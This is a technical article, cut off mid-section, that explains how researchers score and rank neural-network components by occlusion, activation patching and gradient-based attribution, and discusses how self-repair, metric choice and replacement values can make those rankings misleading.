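# Ranking the Internal Components of Neural Networks: Occlusion and Gradient Scores, and When Each Misleads

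## Components, scores and rankings

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs are good. No designer decides what any particular part of the network will do, so researchers who want to know how a trained network arrives at an output often start by scoring each internal part for how much it matters to that output. They then rank the parts by score and study those at the top.

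A component is any part of the network that gets a score, whether it is a single number or the output of a whole layer. Two kinds of score are widely used. Occlusion, or ablation, replaces the numbers a component produces, reruns the rest of the network and records how the output changes. Gradient methods estimate the same change from derivatives, without a separate rerun for each component.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

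Running a network on an input is called a forward pass. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

The backward pass starts from a single number at the output, called the metric. This may be the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, or the score of one particular answer. The pass computes the derivative of the metric with respect to each activation, which is how fast the metric would change if that activation were nudged slightly. Working backwards from the output, it uses the chain rule to compute each layer's derivatives by multiplying those of the next layer by the slopes of the operations in between. Because this produces the derivatives for every layer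 along the way, one backward pass gives the gradient for all components. Training uses the same procedure, so any software that can train a network can also produce these gradients.

Occlusion needs a separate forward pass for each replacement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, compares the number of passes needed to score the connections between components. A gradient method scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass, while a removal method needs a forward pass for each connection it tests.

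### Parts of a convolutional network

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map or channel, with large values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a typical eight-layer network. Its first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to a 224-by-224 colour image. Pooling then keeps only the largest response in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55. Later layers filter those maps in turn, and the last few combine the results into a probability for each class. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and edges, some in the fourth to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects.

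The channel is the usual component in these networks. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) count 4,224 channels in VGG-16, a widely used classifier. Since a channel is a grid and a score is one number, any method has to combine the grid positions. Occlusion can replace the whole grid at once, while a gradient method adds up or averages a contribution from each position.

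A nonlinear function sits between the filtering steps, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope is one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Many transformers instead use a similar but smooth function, the GELU, described in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The GELU multiplies a number $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

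Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalization, which rescales the input to each unit using that unit's mean and variance over a batch of training examples. After training, these statistics are normally frozen, so the operation becomes a fixed multiplication and shift for each channel. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that researchers still debate why batch normalization helps training.

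### Parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block reads the stream, computes an update and adds it back. After layer $\ell$ the stream is therefore a plain sum:

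$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, and the other terms are the updates from the blocks of each layer up to $\ell$.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys at other positions, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and applies a softmax. The softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one. The head uses these results as weights to average the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream. The queries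 and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves. A researcher can score a head's output as a whole, or its queries, keys and values separately. A second softmax at the end of the network turns the logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token, into probabilities.

The MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. The numbers in the expanded list are the MLP neurons. Each neuron's contribution to the stream is its activation times one row of the output matrix, and *Weight Patching* (2026) gives the same decomposition for the gated MLPs of newer models. Because heads and neurons both add vectors to the same stream, they can go into one list. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation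 of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of any part's output. By this definition, a layer of the language model BERT has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads has 64.

Layer normalization rescales the vector at each position to zero mean and unit variance across its entries, then applies a learned scale and shift. Unlike batch normalization, it does not use other examples in the batch (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). Barez and colleagues leave it out of the sum above because, for a given input, it mostly multiplies the vector by one number. But that number depends on everything in the stream, so removing one component slightly changes the scale at which later blocks receive the outputs of all the others.

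Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers also rank directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network, attached to a convolutional network or a transformer, that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. A direction's activation on a given input is its weight in that sum. Occlusion changes this weight and runs the rest of the network on the altered vector. The gradient for a direction is the dot product of that direction with the gradient with respect to the full vector. The approximation is never exact, so the learned directions don't account for all of the original activation.

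### From unit gates to language models

Occlusion and gradient scores both go back to *Skeletonization*, a 1988 paper by Mozer and Smolensky. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus the error with it. Measuring this takes a pass through the training set for every unit. To save computation, they imagined a gate on each unit's output, set to one when the unit works normally and zero when it is removed, and used the derivative of the error with respect to the gate as an estimate of relevance. In a small test where only one of four inputs was needed, both methods ranked that input first, but removal gave it a relevance of 5.36 and the derivative gave it 0.46. The other three inputs scored close to zero with either method.

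Mozer and Smolensky wanted to understand networks as well as trim them. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) argues that the work they inspired turned to deleting individual weights and largely neglected their original interest in what units do.

Interest in explanation returned with large image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply, and when a nearby ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". They also recorded the activity of the strongest channel in the fifth layer. For a picture of a car, that channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so high activity is a poor measure of importance. In the same year, *Deep Inside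 Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient of the class score with respect to the image for a similar purpose. Both methods scored pixels. Molchanov and colleagues later put gates on whole channels and compared gradient estimates of each channel's importance with the effect of actually removing it.

On language models, the common form of occlusion is activation patching, which takes the replacement value from a contrasting input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Attribution patching, a matching gradient-based estimate, soon followed. Both remain in use. *A Circuit for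 Plural Reference* (2026) patches attention heads to find how language models represent and retrieve singular and plural entities. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses a close descendant of Mozer and Smolensky's gates, training an on/off switch for every attention head while the model's weights stay frozen.

### The choices behind a ranking

"Importance" in a neural network is undefined until someone chooses what to score and how. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue this about scores for input features and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. The same argument applies to internal components, where five choices affect the result.

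A researcher first chooses what size of component to rank, such as layers, heads, neurons or learned directions. A group can matter a great deal even if no single member does, for instance when two heads do the same job. Testing every group is infeasible, since it would take $2^{4224}$ evaluations for the channels of VGG-16. Nearly all rankings therefore score components one at a time.

The choice of error measure can reverse a ranking. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units, one that handled a rule covering fifteen cases and one that handled a single exception. When they measured error as the absolute distance from the target, the gradient scores were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked first. The order changed because the slope of squared error approaches zero as the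 output approaches the target, and the network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases best.

The usual metrics for language models are the probability of the right answer, the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. Zhang and Nanda compared them on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found two heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, that push against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda made the contrasting input by swapping names, they found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. Probability can miss such heads because it can't fall much further when it is already near zero.

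The replacement value may be zero, an average or an activation from another input. To create the other input, Zhang and Nanda either swapped the key words for similar ones or added random noise to the key words' vectors. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. On the John-and-Mary task, noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence shows that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping.

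Molchanov and colleagues distinguish the signed change in loss from its absolute size. A component whose removal improves the output is at the bottom of a signed ranking but may be near the top of an absolute one.

The last choice is whether to score components on a single input or average over many. Scores from one input can be fragile. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, one phrasing pointed to layer 16, and two others to layers 12 and 20. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but it also hides components that matter for only a few prompts, and positive and negative effects cancel.

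### What rankings are for

Much current work uses rankings to find circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers want to know which parts produce that behaviour on particular inputs, so they use a narrow metric and a contrasting input that differs only in the detail of interest. The circuit also includes components that work against the answer.

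Pruning deletes components to make a network smaller or faster, so it targets the lowest-ranked ones. These are the components whose removal does the least damage across all the data the network will process, often after further training to recover lost performance. A head that is essential to one rare behaviour may be reasonable to prune, even though it would be a serious omission from a circuit meant to explain that behaviour.

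Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, for example to correct an outdated fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that ranking layers by where a fact appears to be stored does not help in choosing which layer to edit. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and located each by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's name and restores the activations of a few layers at a time. They then edited each fact at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

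*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) later reported the same weak link in other models, and it selects layers from the gradients of the old and new facts instead. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words rather than predict the next one. Causal tracing, a gradient score and the removal of MLP blocks all pointed to the same early-to-middle layers. The best layers to edit overlapped with these but did not match them exactly, and Park and Jo chose each model's edit layers by trying the edits.

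## Scoring a component by removing it

An occlusion score measures the exact change in the metric when a component's output is replaced with another value. Whether it also measures the component's importance depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responds to the change.

### The procedure and its cost

The steps are the same for a channel, a neuron or an attention head.

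1. Run the network on an input $x$ and record the metric, $m(x)$.
2. Choose a replacement value $r$ for component $c$. If it comes from another input, run the network on that input and store the component's activation.
3. Run the network on $x$ again. When the computation reaches $c$, overwrite its activation $a_c$ with $r$ and let every later layer compute from the altered state.
4. Read the metric and subtract the original value:

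$$E_c(x) = m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow r) - m(x)$$

5. Repeat for the next component. Average each component's effect over the inputs and sort.

If the metric is a loss, a positive effect means the component was helping. If the metric is a logit or a difference between logits, a helpful component has a negative effect, and researchers often report the size of the drop instead.

A transformer component has a separate activation at every token position, so step 3 requires choosing which positions to overwrite. Zhang and Nanda overwrite a head's output at all positions at once. For factual recall, they first overwrote MLP outputs only at the last token of the subject's name, and later extended the tests to every position.

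Occlusion takes one forward pass per component per input, plus one pass per input for the original metric, which is practical for large components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so scoring all of them takes 145 passes per prompt, or slightly more if the replacement values come from other prompts. Small components quickly require too many passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each activation would need its own pass.

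### Choosing the replacement value

Replacing a component's value can damage the output in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the component supplied about the input. Spoofing occurs when the new value inserts information of its own, so that later layers may process the input as if it were a different one or enter a state that no training input produced. A score for the component's contribution should reflect deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

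| Replacement value | Where it comes from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No data needed | What does the network compute if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a dataset | How much does the variation between inputs matter? |
| Resampled | Its activation on a randomly chosen input | What happens if the component carries information about an unrelated input? |
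| Counterfactual (activation patching) | Its activation on a matched input that differs in one detail | Does the component carry that detail? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | How well can the rest of the network do with no information from the component? |

Zero is neutral only for a component whose activations normally lie around zero. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 8 on a matching false one. On the true statement, replacing its value with the one from the false statement moves the neuron by 2, while setting it to zero moves it by 10. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero moves it further from its value for "true", which exaggerates the signal the replacement was meant to remove. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) generalises this by treating any replacement as a dose of the component's own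 signal. It points out that with zero, mean or resampled values, the dose depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt.

Replacing a head's output with zeros can also change the scale that layer normalization applies to everything else. If removing the head reduces the norm of the residual stream, all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The norm fell on 100% of these tokens with zeros, 98.75% with the mean and 90.66% with resampling. For another head in that layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

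Replacing an activation with its mean preserves any constant offset that later layers rely on, but the mean may be a value the component never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 half the time and 10 the other half has a mean of 5. A resampled activation does occur naturally, but it may contradict the information other components carry about the current input. The score also depends on which input the researcher draws, so a stable score needs many draws.

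Counterfactual values avoid most of these contradictions because the two inputs differ in only one detail. However, someone has to design the pairs, usually so that they share the same tokens at nearly every position, and for broad behaviours there may be no suitable pairs. The score also reflects only what differs between the two inputs, so a head that detects that a sentence calls for a name will score close to zero if both inputs call for one.

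Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for the best constant instead:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's normal output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered output departs from it. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than $a^*$. This includes random replacements, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Zero, mean and resampled values delete the same information as $a^*$, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

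Spoofing turns out to account for much of the measured damage. Li and Janson scored the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, formally called indirect object identification. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from the mean. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual values. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.590 for zero. Optimal ablation and counterfactual values limit spoofing in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence for both, although counterfactual values are not ground truth. The drawback of optimal ablation is that each component needs its own gradient descent search, which takes many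 passes.

Spoofing matters in vision models too. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. They replaced each block's output with its mean and recorded the drop in accuracy on 50,000 images. As a control, they applied the same change with its channels shuffled. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but is no longer related to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the drops from real and shuffled changes differed by less than 0.05 percentage points on average. Removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, so most of that drop reflects how sensitive the network is at that position. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real replacement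 lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the control can detect lost content.

### Removing from an intact run, restoring in a corrupted one

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. A researcher can copy activations in either direction. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces a component's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the answer gets worse, the component is necessary while everything else is intact. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's clean activation. If this restores the answer, the component is sufficient to do so, given everything the two prompts have in common.

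These tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, denoising detects both and noising detects neither. If the answer requires both heads, the results are reversed.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked every attention head by noising and by denoising, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It fell to 0.509 when the corrupted John-and-Mary sentence contained three unrelated names, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.10 on a task of completing a span of years with a later year. The rankings differ because components interact with the rest of the network, and these interactions grow as the two prompts become less alike. Similar prompts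 therefore give more consistent rankings, but they test a narrower difference. Neither direction is complete on its own, since noising gave low scores to heads that can replace others, and denoising gave scores near zero to heads that detect the repeated name, because these depend on other heads being active at the same time.

Zhang and Nanda used denoising and found that their results depended strongly on which words they corrupted. In the John-and-Mary sentences, where "John" appears twice and the answer is "Mary", three heads of GPT-2 small, called name movers, copy the answer to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", restoring heads one at a time missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every combination of metric and corruption found all three. The second "John" shows which name is repeated, so corrupting it traces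 that information through the network, whereas corrupting the other two words traces the names themselves.

Zhang and Nanda also looked inside the network to find out why random noise and swapping names give different results. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they behave the same way with the names exchanged. Under noise, they divide their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap (1 is full recovery) but only to 0.49 after noise, so noise had evidently damaged more than the information under study.

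The choice of metric affected where the model seemed to process facts. In GPT-2 XL, with swapped subjects and probability as the metric, the effects at the last token of the subject's name added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens. With the logit difference, the ratio was only 1.22. The idea that the model retrieves a fact at the last token of the name therefore looks far stronger when effects are measured by probability.

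Restoring several neighbouring layers together also inflated the peak. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a window of five MLP layers had a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. A high score for a window is therefore evidence about the group and may not hold for any single layer in it.

### Compensation by later components

Even with a good replacement value, occlusion can understate a component's contribution, because later components may compensate for its removal. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer. If later components respond to its removal by adding 0.7 more to that logit, the logit falls by only 0.3.

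The head's direct effect is 1.0. This is the change that would result if all other components kept their original activations. In a transformer no rerun is needed to calculate it, because contributions to the residual stream add up. Multiplying the head's output by the matrix that turns the stream into logits gives the answer, as long as the final normalization factor stays at its original value. The total effect, which occlusion measures, is 0.3. It includes every consequence that passes through later components. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

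$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.3 - (-1.0) = 0.7$$

At least two mechanisms can produce these numbers. In the first, a backup head contributes nothing until the original head is removed, then adds 0.7, so the original head did supply 1.0 to the intact network's answer. In the second, a later neuron subtracts an amount proportional to the head's output, 0.7 in the intact network, and stops when that output is removed. The head and neuron together then supply only 0.3 to the intact network's answer, and the occlusion score is a fair measure of the head's net contribution.

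McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both patterns in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts (15 per test), and measured every layer's direct effect on the top answer before and after. Removing a layer should do at least as much damage as its direct effect suggests, since it should also disrupt any later layer that uses the output. For most layers and prompts, it did less damage. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, lowered it less.

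At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation. Earlier researchers had suspected that compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network so that it cannot depend on any one of them. But DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so compensation must have some other source.

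Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on general text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. For their main test they removed each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and they repeated the analysis on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. In every model family, removing many of the later-layer heads triggered self-repair. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from rescaling by layer normalization, which they roughly estimated to offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from small sets of MLP neurons that had been opposing the head. These sets changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda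 concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

The effect on a ranking is especially clear for the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later removed all three from GPT-2 small. The gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were responsible for part of the repair.

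Ordinary occlusion ranks these backups poorly, since removing one from the intact network changes little. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head with and without the name movers present, and rank heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are absent. This raised the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head from 0.60 to 0.94. The method needs a starting list of primary components, and it did less well across twelve tests on several kinds of head. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of those tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

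Ahmad and colleagues dispute Gong and colleagues' description of the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. They argue that the opposing components are active all the time and that removal only releases them. They tested this by changing the signal gradually. The contribution of a backup that switches on when a signal is lost should stay flat up to some point and then rise, while that of one that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line. They studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. Most of the 68 opposed the signal and the rest reinforced it. In GPT-2 small,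 seven of the ten name-related heads that the test could reach also responded linearly.

The name-mover figures fit this account reasonably well. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the removals, and their response grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. But Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 directions for a connection with words about truth and tested mainly one task, so they have not shown that all compensation works this way. If they are right, the amount of compensation depends on the replacement value, because a larger dose releases more of the opposition. A researcher who switches from mean to zero ablation would then also change how much of the damage later components repair.

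Components often oppose each other in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2, where −1 would be exact opposition. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so correction by the next layer can't be the only source of compensation.

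For vision models, Kousar and Zia found that removing every attention block from a MambaVision model, or every Mamba block, lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing the same blocks one at a time. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, which suggests that when only one block is missing, the remaining blocks make up for what it computed. Because the experiment measured accuracy and did not track how each later block's output changed, it cannot distinguish blocks that respond to a removal from blocks that were already redundant.

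### Effects that averages hide

Averaging over inputs can rank a specialised component below one that hardly matters anywhere. If a head changes the right logit by 2.0 on 2% of tokens and does nothing elsewhere, its average effect is 0.04, which ranks it below a head with an effect of 0.05 on every token. Rushing and Nanda found that large direct effects are concentrated on few tokens, so they report self-repair on the top 2% of tokens for each head. Looking at those tokens separately, or at the whole distribution of effects, reveals specialised components that the average hides.

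When a component's effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others, its score depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so this component would score 0. For their gradient estimates, they take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging, so the same component would score 1. Taking absolute values first keeps components whose role depends on the prompt, but it can also make random fluctuation look like importance, because errors no longer cancel.

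### When the total effect is the right measure

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an answer if one layer produces it in the intact network and others produce it after that layer is removed. This question hardly matters for pruning. An engineer who deletes a component wants to know how the remaining network will perform, including how it compensates for the deletion. The total effect measures this, and it is also the right quantity for predicting the result of a fault or of deliberately switching a component off. In these cases, the replacement should be whatever the component will output afterwards, which is usually zero. The objection that zero creates unnatural states matters less here, because the pruned network will be in those states unless further training adapts it.

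The total effect is also the only one of the two measures that registers early components. A head that detects a repeated name adds little to the logits directly and influences them through the heads that read its output. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Replacing occlusion scores with direct effects would therefore remove one kind of false negative but miss important early components.

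Compensation is a source of error when occlusion is used to explain how the intact network reached its answer. Rushing and Nanda partly defend occlusion. They argue that finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that even a large reduction in their scores leaves them near the top. This works when compensation is moderate and similar across components. The defence is weaker for the name movers, which are central to the task even though removing them together reduced the original logit gap by only about 11%.

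Even for pruning, a total effect is valid only for the network in which it was measured. Removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. An engineer who deletes the lowest-ranked heads from a single list may therefore remove a head and its backup together. Measuring again after each deletion avoids this, but requires another forward pass per input for every component still on the list.

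## Scoring components from gradients

Gradient scores replace most of occlusion's forward passes with an estimate. The ones that need the least computation use the gradient at a single state of the network. Others add up gradients along a path between two states, which takes more computation and makes the score depend on the path as well as the two states.

### A straight-line estimate of removal

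Hold the input $x$ fixed and treat the metric as a function of one component's activation, with every later layer recomputed. Near the actual activation $a_c$, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces this function with its tangent line:

$$m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow r) \approx m(x) + (r - a_c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}$$

Subtracting $m(x)$ from both sides gives an estimate of the occlusion effect:

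$$\hat{E}_c = (r - a_c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}$$

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. For an attention head, the sum is over the entries of its output and over token positions, and for a channel, it is over the positions in the grid.

If the replacement value $r$ is zero, the estimate is $-a_c\cdot\partial m/\partial a_c$. Gradient times activation is the same quantity without the minus sign, so a positive score means the component raises the metric. Apart from sign, it is also Mozer and Smolensky's gate derivative, because if a gate $g$ multiplies the activation, the derivative of the metric with respect to $g$ at $g=1$ is $a_c\cdot\partial m/\partial a_c$.

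If $r$ is the component's activation on a contrasting input, the formula gives attribution patching. The value $r$ can also be a mean or an optimal constant. Because the gradient passes through all later layers, the result estimates the total effect, including any compensation by those layers that a linear approximation can capture.

The estimate is wrong to the extent that the function curves between $a_c$ and $r$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder. Doubling the distance between the two activations doubles the estimate but quadruples the quadratic term, so the method works best when the replacement is close to the original.

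### One backward pass for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives a recipe that scores every activation in a language model from three passes.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those too.
3. Compute the metric on the corrupted run and propagate backwards, storing the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply by the gradient and add up the entries.

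The gradient should come from the run that receives the patch. Nanda's recipe estimates denoising, which patches the corrupted run, so it takes the gradient there. Noising patches the clean run, so estimating it requires the clean run's gradient. Kramár and colleagues use that gradient, as do Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same formula for heads and MLP blocks.

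A single backward pass is enough to estimate every component's effect because all the estimates start from the same state. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) writes the metric as a function $F(t_1,\dots,t_N)$, where $t_i$ is the fraction of component $i$'s patch that is applied. The exact effect of component $i$ is the change in $F$ when $t_i$ goes from 0 to 1 and the other fractions stay at 0, and measuring it takes a separate run for each $i$. The estimate is the slope of $F$ in direction $i$ at the starting point, and one backward pass produces all $N$ slopes.

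Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole method takes about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation.

The estimates also add up within a layer. A block's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Nanda warns against adding scores across layers. An early head's score already includes its effect through a later head, so adding the later head's score counts that effect twice.

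### Integrated gradients and completeness

The gradient at one point can be zero even when a component matters. In an example adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), a neuron computes $h = 2x$ and the rest of the network outputs $\min(h, 1)$. At $x=1$, the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 1. Small changes to $h$ don't affect the output, so gradient times activation is 0, but setting the neuron to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

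Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for scoring inputs, avoids this by adding up gradients on the way from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The reference is typically a black image or a vector of zeros. Write $x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the blend of the two, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

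where $F$ is the metric as a function of the input. Each input gets credit for the distance it moves multiplied by the average slope along the path.

These scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the whole change in the metric. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the path is $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives

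$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

In the example, with 0 as the reference, the output rises with slope 2 until $x=0.5$ and is flat afterwards. The integral is therefore 1, which matches the change in the output.

Integrated gradients goes from the reference to the actual state, whereas occlusion moves a component away from its actual state. Their scores therefore have opposite signs, and a component that raises the metric has a positive integrated-gradients score.

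### Conductance and its relatives

The same path through the inputs can also give scores for hidden neurons. As the input moves from $x'$ to $x$, each neuron's activation $h_j(\alpha)$ changes.

The simplest score averages the gradient with respect to the neuron. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define internal influence as this average over any chosen distribution of inputs. A single image gives the ordinary gradient, and all images of one class give a score for that class. For inputs spread evenly along the path, the formula is

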